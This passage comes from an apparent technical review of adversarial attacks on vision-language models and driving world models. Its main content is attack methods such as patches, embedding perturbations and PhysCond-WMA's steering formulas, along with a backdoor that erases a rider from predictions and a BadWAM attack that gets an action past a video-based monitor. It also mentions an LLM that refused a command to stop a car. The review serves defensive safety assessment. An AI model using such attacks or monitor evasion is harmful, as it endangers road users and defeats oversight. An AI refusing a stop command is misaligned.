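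Errors of description are also hard to separate from errors of decision in the patch studies. In the crosswalk scenario, the target answer was to accelerate because the road was clear, so the patch was optimised to produce the false description and the wrong action together. The highway scenario separates them better because its target was a turn towards the barrier, with no claim that the barrier was absent. In the companion study, the highway attack succeeded in 76% to 82% of frames and the crosswalk attack in 68% to 73%. A VLM can apparently recommend an unsafe action while still recognising the hazard.

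### Are VLMs inherently more robust?

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*. They fine-tuned six general-purpose VLMs for three driving tasks and compared them with conventional networks trained for the same tasks. The sign images came from a German traffic-sign dataset, and the others from CARLA. The table shows the accuracy lost under attack, in percentage points, for VLMs that each handled a single task. The averages are calculated from the paper's individual results.

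| Task | Attack | Conventional networks | VLMs, average | VLMs, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising traffic signs | Shadows on signs | 39 and 73 | 12.7 | 8.6–15.8 |
| Keeping to the lane | Patch on the road | 40 | 7.8 | 0.3–14.3 |
| Detecting vehicles | Camouflage | 33 or 35 | 5.4 | 0.1–7.1 |

(The paper gives both 33 and 35 points for the vehicle detector.)

The abstract gives the VLMs' average accuracy loss as under 8%, but the individual results average 8.7 points for these models and 8.3 for models that handled all three tasks. Every VLM lost more than 8 points on traffic signs. Even so, the VLMs lost far less accuracy than the conventional networks.

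None of the attacks was designed for a VLM. Other researchers had developed the shadows to fool sign classifiers, the road patches to fool lane-keeping systems and the camouflage to fool vehicle detectors. MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe them as black-box attacks that none of the models had encountered in training, and report no optimisation against the VLMs. The VLMs therefore faced only transfer attacks, which gave them the same advantage that the classical method had in the early MRI tests.

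The conventional networks may have had a similar advantage. The paper doesn't say which network the adversarial images were computed on. The shadow attack reduced the classifier in its original study to 1.77% accuracy, but one of the networks here still classified 56% of the signs correctly. If all the attacks were computed on other models, the comparison is fair, but it measures only resistance to transferred attacks.

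That kind of resistance can still be useful. An attack on a vehicle's ordinary detector might not fool a VLM, so a disagreement between the two could reveal the attack. MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose running them in parallel. One of their VLMs took 851 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor, but a newer one took 80, within the limit of about 100 milliseconds they give for vehicle perception.

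The results don't support the claim that VLMs are inherently robust to an attacker who knows about them. In the transfer study, which shares three authors with this paper, patches optimised for driving VLMs succeeded in 72% to 86% of frames. The models and tasks were different, so the two papers don't directly contradict each other, but the high success rates show that a model isn't robust just because it is a VLM.

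### Simple attacks on deployed models

The driving VLMs in these studies are research models, most with about 7 to 9 billion parameters, and commercial VLMs might be harder to fool. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested six deployed models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They deliberately used an existing method, running PGD on several public CLIP models at once with the embedding attack described above. They then submitted the resulting images to the deployed models, whose weights and architecture they did not know. They usually changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps.

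In one experiment, researchers moved photographs of eight well-documented historical events towards the embedding of the words "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the photograph was authentic. The table shows how often each model called the event fake.

| Model | Called fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
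| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

In another experiment, the researchers altered photographs of ten public figures to make models mistake each person for each of the other nine. They left out two models that refuse to identify people. The four models tested named the intended person in 22% to 54% of the 90 cases and failed to name the real one in 84% to 96%, so targeted attacks succeeded much less often than untargeted ones.

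Zhang and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds, because a real attacker could try several versions of an image privately and publish only one that works. They conclude that robustness to altered images is now a practical safety problem. The results are strong evidence that general-purpose VLMs are not inherently robust, since a basic attack on public encoders fooled models from several companies.

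They did not test driving. Their attacker controlled every pixel of a still image and could run 15,000 optimisation steps on it, whereas a roadside attacker controls only part of a changing scene. Images with prominent text were harder to use in the attack, probably because the models read the text separately, and pictures of medicine boxes needed a budget of 32 brightness steps. Road signs with words might therefore be harder to disguise than pedestrians or barriers.

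The perturbations were also not fully invisible. Long answers sometimes revealed the attack by naming the object the attacker had imitated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that encouraging VLMs to explain their reasoning could help users notice such mismatches. In a vehicle, software acts on the answer within a fraction of a second, so explanations would help only if another program compared them with what the other sensors had detected.

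## World models that generate driving video

A driving world model generates video of what a vehicle's cameras would record over the next few moments, whereas the vision-language models in the previous section describe a road scene in words. An attacker can try to make the world model generate video that looks realistic but is false.

### What a driving world model takes in

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *DriveDreamer*, built a world model on Stable Diffusion, an image diffusion model, and trained it on nuScenes. This collection has 700 training and 150 validation videos, each about 20 seconds long and recorded by six cameras around the car. DriveDreamer can use five kinds of input:

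- a high-definition (HD) map with lane boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings, projected onto the camera image
- a 3D box around each road user, with its category
- a first camera frame
- the car's recent actions, recorded as speed and heading
- text that sets the weather or time of day

The network that estimates the noise receives the map and the boxes at every denoising step, so they influence the video from the first rough shapes to the last details. The future map and boxes are unknown during driving, so a separate module predicts how they will change given the car's actions. The model then outputs 16 frames of video and 16 future driving actions.

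*DriveDreamer-2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made the inputs easier to produce. A user types a request, such as a car cutting in on a rainy day. A language model converts the request into vehicle paths, a diffusion model draws a matching map, and the video generator renders all six camera views together.

Engineers use such models in three ways, the first of which is to produce training data. The boxes given to the generator also label the video, so nobody has to annotate it. Wang and colleagues added 4,000 generated images to the real training data of BEVFusion, a 3D object detector. Its mean average precision (mAP), a detection score out of 100, rose from 32.8 to 35.8.

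Another use is to test a planner on scenes that would be rare or dangerous on a real road. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes CounterScene, which uses a world model to find such scenes. CounterScene raised the collision rate in long simulations to 22.7%, compared with 12.3% for the strongest earlier method. A higher rate is better here because the aim is to expose failures.

A vehicle can also run the model while driving, to predict what will happen next. *Driving into the Future* (2023) describes a world model that works with existing planners in this way, and DriveDreamer predicts driving actions directly.

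### The objective of PhysCond-WMA

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When World Models Dream Wrong*, presented PhysCond-WMA in February 2026. They describe it as the first white-box attack on a world model through its "physical conditions", meaning the map and the boxes. In simpler notation than theirs, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_\delta\ a\,\|\delta\|_2^2+b\,\mathbb{E}_t[D_t]-c\,A_t$$

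Here $\delta$ is the change to the map and boxes, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. At denoising step $t$, $x_t$ is the clean video in compressed form, the loss $D_t$ measures how far the attacked video is from $x_t$, and $A_t$ is the attacked video's similarity to a target the attacker chose. The first term keeps the change small, the second keeps the attacked video close to the clean one so that it still looks real, and the third makes it resemble the target. Guo and colleagues measured similarity to the target with SSCD, a network built to detect copied images.

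An image generator made each target by redrawing part of a real frame. In one example it added a yellow "SLOW DOWN" sign beside the road, and in another a silver car in the nearest lane.

### Preserving quality, then steering the content

The attack runs during the generator's 25 denoising steps. Write $\eta_t$ for the network's normal noise estimate. In the quality-preserving stage, the attacker replaces it with

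$$\tilde\eta_t=\eta_t+0.1\,\nabla_{x_t}D_t$$

Each denoising step subtracts the noise estimate, so adding this gradient pulls the attacked video towards the clean one. The stage ends when the loss falls below 0.15. By then the video has a realistic overall structure, but the remaining steps can still change its content.

The steering stage uses

$$\tilde\eta_t=0.9\,\eta_t+0.1\left[\nabla_{x_t}A_t-0.6\,\nabla_{x_t}D_t\right]$$

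The normal estimate keeps most of the weight, so the target's influence has to build up over many steps. Guo and colleagues call this an exponential moving average, but the formula has no term from earlier steps, so the influence can build up only in the video itself.

The signs in this formula also seem wrong. Because the sampler subtracts the estimate, a positive gradient of $A_t$ would make the video less similar to the target, and the negative gradient of the loss would push it away from the clean video. Guo and colleagues intend the opposite of both effects, so the code they ran probably differs from the printed formula.

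Both stages were necessary in tests on DriveDreamer-2. When the attack had a target, human raters judged the full attack successful on 55% of videos, compared with 3% for the quality-preserving stage alone and 11% for the steering stage alone.

### Is access to the map and boxes enough?

The objective changes the map and boxes, but neither formula above does, and the published algorithm never updates $\delta$. The algorithm takes the map and boxes as given and replaces the noise estimate inside the generator. As written, the attack requires control of the sampler, the code that carries out the denoising steps, so someone who can only edit a map file or move a box could not run it.

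That makes the attack less relevant to outsiders. Anyone who controls the sampler could alter the finished video instead, just as someone with access to a scanner's raw data could replace the finished medical image. PhysCond-WMA would still be useful to a dishonest supplier of simulation software, for example, because its false videos look plausible. But if the inputs stay the same, the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense.

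One experiment seems to suggest that PhysCond-WMA does change the map and box inputs. Guo and colleagues report targeted success rates of 40% for attacks on the map alone, 39% for the boxes alone and 55% for both. They do not explain how a change to the noise estimate can be confined to the map or the boxes, so their code may include a step that the algorithm omits. They also give no perturbation budget for either input. Later surveys, including *Agentic World Modeling* and *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), nevertheless describe PhysCond-WMA as an attack on the map and box inputs.

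A clearer test would keep the sampler unchanged and alter only the inputs, within a stated limit such as moving each lane line by at most 20 centimetres. Without a limit, the test could count correct behaviour as a failure. For example, if an attacker deletes a car's bounding box and the car disappears from the video, the generator has worked correctly.

An attacker might also reach these inputs indirectly. Wang and colleagues note that the map and boxes can come from perception networks instead of human annotators. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) describes attacks that use a scene generator to make a mapping network add or remove road boundaries in the map it builds from camera images. If a vehicle passed the false map to a world model, the predicted video might be false too, but neither paper tests this.

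### FID and FVD

Guo and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). To compute FID, a program passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network and records the network's internal features. It then compares the two sets:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

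where $\mu$ is the average of the features in each set and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. FVD uses the same formula with features from a video-recognition network, so it also responds to unnatural motion. Lower is better for both.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1, and a car vanishing from a clip shifts the feature's value by 1. The distance is 1 if the car vanishes from every clip, but only about 0.003 if it vanishes from 5 clips in 100.

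FID and FVD also don't compare each video with its own map and boxes. If a car disappears from one clip and a similar car appears in another whose boxes include no car, both videos are wrong, but the averages over the whole set may not change. A small rise in FID and FVD therefore shows that the videos still look like typical driving footage, but not that they contain the right vehicles.

### Results on two generators

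The table gives the results on nuScenes, with 100 generated videos per attack. The last two columns give the percentage of videos in which the raters judged the attack successful.

| Generator | Attack | FID | FVD | GPT-5 | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDreamer | None | 52.6 | 452.0 | – | – |
| DriveDreamer | Untargeted | 54.9 | 481.6 | 12% | 25% |
| DriveDreamer | Targeted | 54.1 | 474.3 | 19% | 41% |
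| DriveDreamer-2 | None | 18.4 | 74.9 | – | – |
| DriveDreamer-2 | Untargeted | 21.6 | 77.3 | 18% | 32% |
| DriveDreamer-2 | Targeted | 20.5 | 75.7 | 30% | 55% |

On average, the attacks raised FID by 9% and FVD by 3.9%. The largest increase was 17%, in the FID of DriveDreamer-2 under the untargeted attack.

The baselines make these percentages uncertain. Guo and colleagues attacked a copy of DriveDreamer that they had trained themselves, and it was much weaker than the original. Its FID was 52.6, more than three times the 14.9 that Wang and colleagues published.

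Guo and colleagues used the released DriveDreamer-2 model, and their results without an attack exactly match those of Zhao and colleagues, an FID of 18.4 and an FVD of 74.9. But Zhao and colleagues got those scores by giving the model a full video from one camera. When they gave it only the first frame from each camera, they got 11.2 and 55.7. Guo and colleagues say they used images as input. If they did so for DriveDreamer-2 too, the right FID baseline is 11.2, and the targeted attack raised FID by 83% instead of 11%.

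The paper concludes that stronger generators are more vulnerable because small changes spread through them more consistently. However, it tests only two generators, one of them a poor copy, which is not enough to establish this.

### Why people and GPT-5 disagreed

The success rates are based on raters' judgements of the videos, not on how often the chosen target appeared. Raters scored each video from 0 to 1 on how hard it was to recognise road users and markings, how implausible the motion was and how unsafely the car behaved. An attack counted as a success if the average score was above 0.5. The supplement gives reasons for ten of the successes. These include a car moving wrongly at a red light, a bus turning into a truck and missing lane markings, but none of the reasons is that the target object appeared.

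GPT-5 and the 20 volunteers, who had driving experience, used the same criteria. Guo and colleagues argue that GPT-5 relies on appearance and short stretches of video, while people notice changes over a whole clip. Their example is the bus that becomes a truck, which people counted as a success and GPT-5 did not.

Another possible explanation is the scoring rules. Raters score each of the six cameras and average the results, and a camera that shows no risky situation gets 0.2 for behaviour. If a pedestrian vanishes from the front view and the car drives on, the video scores only 0.22, even when that view gets the worst possible score on everything and the other five are perfect. Under these rules, GPT-5 was probably right to reject a truck that was clearly visible in one view. Instead of answering the question on the form, the volunteers may have judged whether something was wrong with the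 video, which is a more useful question.

It is also unclear how the raters treated poor images. The steering stage alone produced the worst FVD, 105.0, and Guo and colleagues attribute its low success rate to poor quality. But blurred videos score higher on the raters' form, which should have made success more likely.

Guo and colleagues report no scores for clean videos, so some of the attacks counted as successes may be ordinary generation errors, especially with their weak copy of DriveDreamer. On DriveDreamer-2, the quality-preserving stage alone succeeded 3% to 4% of the time, which suggests that the volunteers did not flag every video. But they had seen examples of successful attacks beforehand, and mixing in clean videos would have shown whether they expected to find errors.

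If the human judgements are right, GPT-5 is a poor filter. It flagged 30 of the 100 targeted videos from DriveDreamer-2, so it missed at least 25 of the 55 that people flagged. A company that generates thousands of clips could not have people watch them all and would probably rely on an automated check like this.

### Training a detector on attacked video

An attack can harm training because the labels come from the boxes. If a car disappears from the video but its box remains, a detector trained on that video learns to detect a car on an empty road. Guo and colleagues added 800 frames from 100 attacked videos to a detector's training data and report that its performance fell by about 4%.

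However, the clean results used for comparison appear to come from the generators' original papers. The table shows what those papers describe. NDS, the nuScenes detection score, combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and size.

| Generated images added to real data | Detector | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | FCOS3D | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| 4,000 clean, from DriveDreamer | FCOS3D | 30.9 | 38.3 |
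| 800 attacked, from DriveDreamer | FCOS3D | 29.8 | 37.6 |
| None | StreamPETR | 31.7 | 43.5 |
| Clean, from DriveDreamer-2 | StreamPETR | 32.9 | 45.4 |
| 800 attacked, from DriveDreamer-2 | FCOS3D | 30.4 | 41.6 |

For DriveDreamer, the score fell from 30.9 with 4,000 clean images from the original generator to 29.8 with 800 attacked frames from the weaker copy. The attack, the weaker generator or the smaller number of images could explain the fall. The score with attacked frames is only 0.4 points lower than with no generated images, and Guo and colleagues do not report repeated training runs that would show whether this difference exceeds normal variation.

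The comparison for DriveDreamer-2 is worse. Guo and colleagues label 31.7 as the result with clean generated data, but Zhao and colleagues got the same figure with real data alone. Zhao and colleagues also used StreamPETR as their detector, while Guo and colleagues name FCOS3D as theirs.

False video plausibly harms a detector, but these numbers do not measure by how much, because the experiment lacks a control detector trained with 800 clean frames from the same generator. Engineers could also run an existing detector on the generated videos and discard any video where the detected objects do not match the boxes.

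### The 20% loss in planning

Guo and colleagues also say that training on attacked videos worsened planning by about 20%. However, this figure seems to concern prediction during driving rather than training, because the clean row in their planning table matches the results Wang and colleagues published for DriveDreamer's own predictions of where the car should go. The open-loop test compares a predicted path for the next three seconds with the path the human driver took.

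| Method | Uses camera images | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | No | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.14% |
| DriveDreamer | Yes | 0.29 m | 0.15% |
| DriveDreamer under attack | Yes | 0.33 m | 0.19% |

The attack increased the error by 14% and the collision rate by 27%. In absolute terms, the path moved by 4 centimetres and collisions rose by four per 10,000 predictions.

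AD-MLP, which predicts the car's path from its past motion without camera images, has the same collision rate as the attacked DriveDreamer. The attack may have cancelled the benefit of the cameras. But AD-MLP also does almost as well as the best methods on this test, so the test is a poor way to measure how false images affect driving.

Neither experiment covers the remaining use, which is testing a planner inside generated video. Guo and colleagues did not run the closed-loop test this would need, in which engineers count how often the planner passes a scene it should have failed. *WMAttack* (2026), from some of the same researchers, describes closed-loop attacks on agents that use a world model to choose their actions. The attacker alters the images the agent receives but not its surroundings, so the results concern prediction during operation, not the reliability of a simulator.

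### Attacks through the camera image

Attacks published later in 2026 alter only the input image, though they use full access to the model to compute the change. *BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) attacks two models that generate video from one image and a series of user commands. These models start each piece of video from noise, and a network estimates how to turn that noise into video. The attack makes the estimated change as small as possible, so much of the noise remains. Each new piece builds on the previous one, so the damage accumulates.

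The attacker does not know which commands the user will give. Shen and colleagues therefore searched for camera movements on which the current perturbation worked badly, improved it on those, and repeated the process. This helped only slightly on average.

A perturbation with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 lowered an image-quality score for Astra, a model controlled by camera movements, from 0.69 to 0.51. Random noise with the same mean and variance left the score at 0.68, so the pattern of the perturbation caused the damage. These results show that a small change to an input can ruin generated video. The published algorithm for PhysCond-WMA does not establish this. But the video collapses visibly, and a simple quality check would probably catch it. The test images were landscapes and scenes from a video game, and neither of the two models tested was built for driving.

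*BadWAM* (2026) describes an attack on models that predict both a future and an action. The attack changes the action while keeping the predicted future close to normal, so a monitor that approves an action because the predicted video looks safe would miss it.

Backdoors planted during training are a separate threat. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) altered 5% of the sequences used to fine-tune a driving world model, which then erased a particular delivery rider from its predictions in 92.5% of tests. They did not measure closed-loop collisions.

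### Training the encoder to resist attacks

In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) studied world models that encode an image into a latent representation and predict how that representation will change after each action. Their "state hallucination" attack slightly alters an image so that its representation is almost the same as that of an image of a different situation, as in the latent attack on autoencoders. The model then predicts the future from the wrong starting point.

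The "dynamic shift" attack leaves the starting point usable but changes the predicted effect of each action, so that "stop" might have the predicted effect of "speed up". When engineers train a driving policy inside the model, the policy learns the wrong action if the effects are swapped. A false starting point changes which situations the policy practises, but not the best action in each one.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that protecting only the predictor cannot solve the problem. Suppose an altered image of a blocked road gets the same code as an image of a clear one. The predictor receives identical input both times and must give the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of the images.

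They therefore trained the encoder on attacked images, and report significantly better robustness on four families of world models, including NVIDIA's Cosmos 3. Their illustrated examples are simulated control tasks, not driving. The method could help a vehicle that predicts the future from camera images. It would not protect a generator like DriveDreamer from a false map or from someone who controls its sampler, because neither attack has to pass through the image encoder.

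## Assessing the safety of a pipeline with generative components

Each component in the pipeline works on the output of the previous one, so a safety assessment has to follow errors through the whole chain to the point where they could hurt someone. Training one component, such as the encoder of a world model, to resist attacks does not make a vehicle safe.

### How an error changes along the chain

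An error can shrink, grow or change in kind as it passes through the pipeline. A codec may smooth out a faint perturbation before it reaches the detector, or amplify it. The codec may also erase a pedestrian, an error that testing the detector alone will not reveal.

In *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026), Radanliev, Santos and Maple conclude from a literature review that vulnerabilities spread from perception to decisions and actions, and that no single defence protects every layer. In their own experiments, they attacked only two image classifiers, so they did not measure this spread.

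The simplest mathematical limit on an error's growth multiplies the sensitivities of the components. Let $K_C$ be the Lipschitz constant of the codec $C$, the most by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and let $K_D$ be the constant of the detector's score $D$. Then

$$|D(C(x+\delta))-D(C(x))|\ \le\ K_D\,K_C\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Suppose the detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.9 and reports one whenever the score is at least 0.5. To hide the pedestrian, an attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.4. Suppose also that $K_C$ is 5 and $K_D$ is 2. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 8 brightness steps per value allows a perturbation with an L2 length of up to 12.2, so the bound lets the score change by ten times that, or 122. Since the score only ranges from 0 to 1, the bound doesn't exclude any possible change in it, including one that hides the pedestrian.

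Conversely, the bound's guarantee that the detector still reports the pedestrian covers only perturbations of length 0.04 or less. Spread evenly over the image, a perturbation of length 0.04 changes each pixel value by one thirty-eighth of a brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store.

Real constants may be much larger. The VAEs with built-in Lipschitz constants, described earlier, worked best with values of about 5 to 10 for the encoder and the same for the decoder, or 25 to 100 for the two combined. For a network without such constraints, an engineer can multiply the limits of the individual layers, but fifty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.2 give a product of about 9,100.

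A codec that rounds its code has no finite Lipschitz constant at all, because two numbers just below and just above a half round to different integers however close they are. For a code $y$ of $n$ numbers, rounded by $Q$, the best general statement is

$$\|Q(y')-Q(y)\|_2\ \le\ \|y'-y\|_2+\sqrt{n}$$

With 10,000 numbers, the extra term is 100, and the decoder can enlarge it. The term remains even when the attacker's perturbation is almost zero, so the product bound cannot certify such a codec for any perturbation budget.

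### Why separate tests are not enough

The product bound is also loose because it assumes that the detector is most sensitive to the changes the codec amplifies most. A chain with only two numbers shows when this happens. The codec multiplies the first number by 5 and the second by 0.2, and the detector computes a score from the results.

| Detector's score | Detector's constant | Product bound | True sensitivity of the chain |
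|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × first + 2 × second | 2.0 | 10.0 | 0.64 |
| 2 × first + 0.1 × second | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Both detectors are equally sensitive when tested alone, but one codec-detector chain is about 16 times as sensitive as the other. The difference depends on whether the codec amplifies the changes that the detector responds to, which testing each component separately does not measure.

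Using the same perturbation budget for every component can also mislead engineers about the safety of the pipeline. Suppose they test the codec and the detector separately, allowing changes of up to 4 brightness steps in each test. The codec passes because no value in its decoded image moves by more than 12 steps, and the detector passes because it withstands changes of 4. In the vehicle, however, the detector may receive changes of 12, which are larger than any it was tested on. Conversely, a detector can fail its own test and still be safe in the pipeline if the codec removes every perturbation that would have fooled it.

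Engineers can get tighter bounds by applying formal methods, which track every output that a set of inputs could produce, to the whole chain at once. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a 2025 survey, lists a 2023 ISO/IEC standard on using such methods to assess neural networks. But the calculation becomes harder as the networks grow, and it is particularly hard for a diffusion model that runs a large network many times. Engineers will therefore have to assess most pipelines of this kind mainly by attacking the complete chain.

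### When the monitor and the detector fail together

A monitor can catch a detector's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame in 1,000 and the monitor fails to raise an alarm in one in 100. If the failures were independent, both would fail in one frame in 100,000. But if half of the detector's misses happen because the codec erased the pedestrian, and the monitor also works on the decoded frame, both fail in at least one frame in 2,000, which is 50 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

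The assumption that two components fail independently is even less reliable under attack, because an adaptive attacker searches for inputs on which both fail. Multiplying their separate failure rates is then unjustified. Two networks with different names may also have the same weaknesses because they share an image encoder, training photographs or a supplier.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a runtime monitor called FAME as a verifiable safety mechanism, with records that link each safety goal to the monitor's verdicts. These records help investigators reconstruct what the monitor did, but they do not show that it would have detected an attack that fooled the detector. Engineers have to test that by attacking the detector and monitor together and counting how often both fail. A monitor that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, is more plausibly independent of the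 detector than one that examines the same decoded frames, but it may still share a clock, computer or tracking software with the detector.

### What the assessment has to specify

To test a claim that a pipeline is "robust to adversarial attacks", an assessor must first define what the attacker can do and what counts as harm. The table gives these definitions for a hypothetical shuttle bus that drives at up to 30 km/h. A learned codec compresses the shuttle's camera frames, a central computer restores them, and a detector checks them for pedestrians. A tracker confirms a pedestrian after three detections in a row, and the shuttle then brakes. A separate monitor uses lidar.

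| Item | Choice for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| Harm | The shuttle enters a crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it |
| Input the attacker controls | One printed panel beside the road, but nothing inside the vehicle |
| Attacker's knowledge | All the weights and software, including the monitor's |
| Budget | Any pattern on a panel of up to 1 by 1.5 metres that does not cover the pedestrian |
| Measure of success | The shuttle fails to stop in time |
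| Adaptive attack | Optimised through the codec, detector, tracker and monitor together |
| Independence | The monitor does not receive camera frames |

The measure of success matters because a per-frame failure rate does not determine whether the shuttle stops. With a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle has to start responding about 16 metres before the crosswalk. Between 29 and 16 metres, a camera taking ten frames per second records about 16 frames. If the panel hides the pedestrian in eight of them, the detector's failure rate is 50%. When those are alternate frames, the tracker never gets three detections in a row and the shuttle does not brake. When they are the first eight frames, the shuttle stops in time.

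### A safety argument for the shuttle

A safety argument breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. The main claim here is that no panel within the budget can make the shuttle enter an occupied crosswalk. This claim needs at least the following support.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An outsider cannot alter frames inside the vehicle | Security tests of the camera, network and software updates | An unprotected maintenance port |
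| 2. The codec keeps every pedestrian the shuttle must stop for | Comparison of original and decoded frames, person by person, with and without attacks | An average quality score that hides a missing person |
| 3. No panel prevents the tracker from confirming a pedestrian in time | Adaptive attacks on the whole camera chain in closed-loop tests, with ordinary posters as a control | A stronger attack |
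| 4. The monitor stops the shuttle if the camera chain fails | Joint attacks, counts of joint failures, and tests in rain and fog | A fault in software that both share |
| 5. The shuttle responds within half a second | Timing on the vehicle's own computer, including inputs designed to slow it down | Tests on faster hardware |
| 6. Simulated runs predict real ones | The same scenes run in the simulator and on a test track | Difficult scenes missing from the simulator |

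Claim 3 is the hardest to support, because one attack's failure does not prove that others would fail. Engineers should at least show that their attack works when they enlarge the panel or let it cover the pedestrian. If 300 test runs then produce no collision, they can be 95% confident that the collision rate under those attacks and conditions is below 1%. A better attack could still cause collisions more often.

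When the evidence for claim 3 is weak, the manufacturer can rely more on the monitor or restrict the shuttle. If its speed is limited to 15 km/h, the shuttle needs to respond only about 5 metres before the crosswalk. The camera then records about 58 frames instead of 16 between 29 metres and that point, so the attacker has to suppress detections for much longer. Unlike a purifier, a lower speed limit does not require guessing which attacks will appear.

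Claim 5 needs its own test because a correct answer can arrive too late, as the attacks that stalled a codec's encoder showed. NIST classifies "energy-latency" attacks, which need only query access, as attacks on a system's availability. A perception pipeline should therefore have a time limit after which the vehicle slows down without waiting for the generative component.

A real safety argument may end with claims that nobody can yet support. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) wrote such an argument for a car that a large language model steers in response to spoken commands. They identified two causes of hazardous delays in steering: the model may not act as its users intend, or it may respond too slowly. They tested four general-purpose models with 30 commands. Some answers took less than 0.1 seconds and others took many seconds, and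 one model refused an instruction to stop.

Feakins and colleagues marked several parts of their argument as incomplete, including the safety monitor, because it was unclear how such a monitor would work. They also point out that a carmaker has little control over how an outside developer trains such a model. The same is true of a VLM or world model that a carmaker buys. If the supplier changes the model, earlier attack results may no longer apply, and the carmaker has to repeat the tests.

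### Evidence from a generative simulator

Simulation is attractive when failures are rare, because engineers would need about three million independent encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the shuttle fails in fewer than one in a million. In Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, a safety manager at an automotive supplier describes growing interest in using generative AI to create test cases and simulate scenarios. But if the generated scenes are wrong, adding more of them makes the estimated failure rate more precise without correcting its error.

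Suppose a planner fails in 2% of scenes with a pedestrian, and a generative simulator leaves the pedestrian out of 10% of those scenes. If the omissions are random, the measured failure rate is 1.8%, a minor error. But the simulator may most often omit pedestrians who are small, distant or poorly lit, and those are also the ones that cause planners to fail. If it omits the pedestrian from half of the scenes the planner would have failed, the measured rate falls to 1%, and if it does so in all of them, the rate falls to zero.

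Validation therefore has to cover the content of each scene. Engineers can check that every requested person and vehicle appears in the video, in the right place and for the right length of time. FID and FVD cannot measure this. A detector can help, but it should not be the one under test, which might miss the same pedestrians during validation as it does during the test.

Engineers also need to know whether the vehicle's software reacts the same way to generated and real scenes. They can recreate some test-track runs in the simulator and compare detections, braking times and failures. The comparison has to include scenes in which the vehicle fails on the track, because agreement on easy runs is not enough.

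Attacks need a separate comparison between simulated and real results. A video generator may blur the fine pattern on an adversarial panel or replace it with an ordinary advertisement, much as a purifier would, so an attack that fails in the simulator might still work on the road. An attack can also succeed only in the simulator because it exploits a flaw specific to generated images. Engineers can distinguish these cases by printing some of the panels and testing them in front of the real camera.

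### Standards and law

Two ISO standards for road vehicles apply to much of this assessment. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly. It explicitly includes the shortcomings of AI-based algorithms and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input. But it excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, as well as cybersecurity threats, for which it refers engineers to ISO/SAE 21434.

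An adversarial panel at the roadside fits neither standard neatly. It is part of the vehicle's surroundings, which ISO 21448 covers, but someone put it there as an attack, and it exploits a weakness in perception without breaking into any computer. A safety team and a security team could each assume the other is responsible for it. The second edition of ISO 21448, now in preparation, still excludes cybersecurity threats from its published scope.

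*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this approach to AI components. It covers AI that performs a vehicle function and AI used as a safety mechanism, so it applies to a purifier or a monitor as well as a detector. Developers have to build an assurance argument for their own project, because ISO considers AI too varied and fast-changing for detailed general requirements.

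According to Feakins and colleagues, the document recommends adversarial and robustness testing among its methods for value alignment, meaning that the system behaves as people intend. This is an odd category for tests on perturbed camera frames. The detailed table of contents in ISO's August 2024 draft has entries for unfamiliar data and robust learning, but none for adversarial inputs or generative models. The draft's example assurance argument is for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but developers do not train most codecs or diffusion models this way.

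Engineers can still account for an attacker in the process. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how engineers following ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements partly from a definition of the inputs the AI system should handle. That definition could include the attacker's budget, such as the size and position of the shuttle's panel.

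Dividing the safety target between components is harder. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. Setting such targets is difficult because, as the two-number example shows, two detectors can meet the same target and still produce chains with very different sensitivities.

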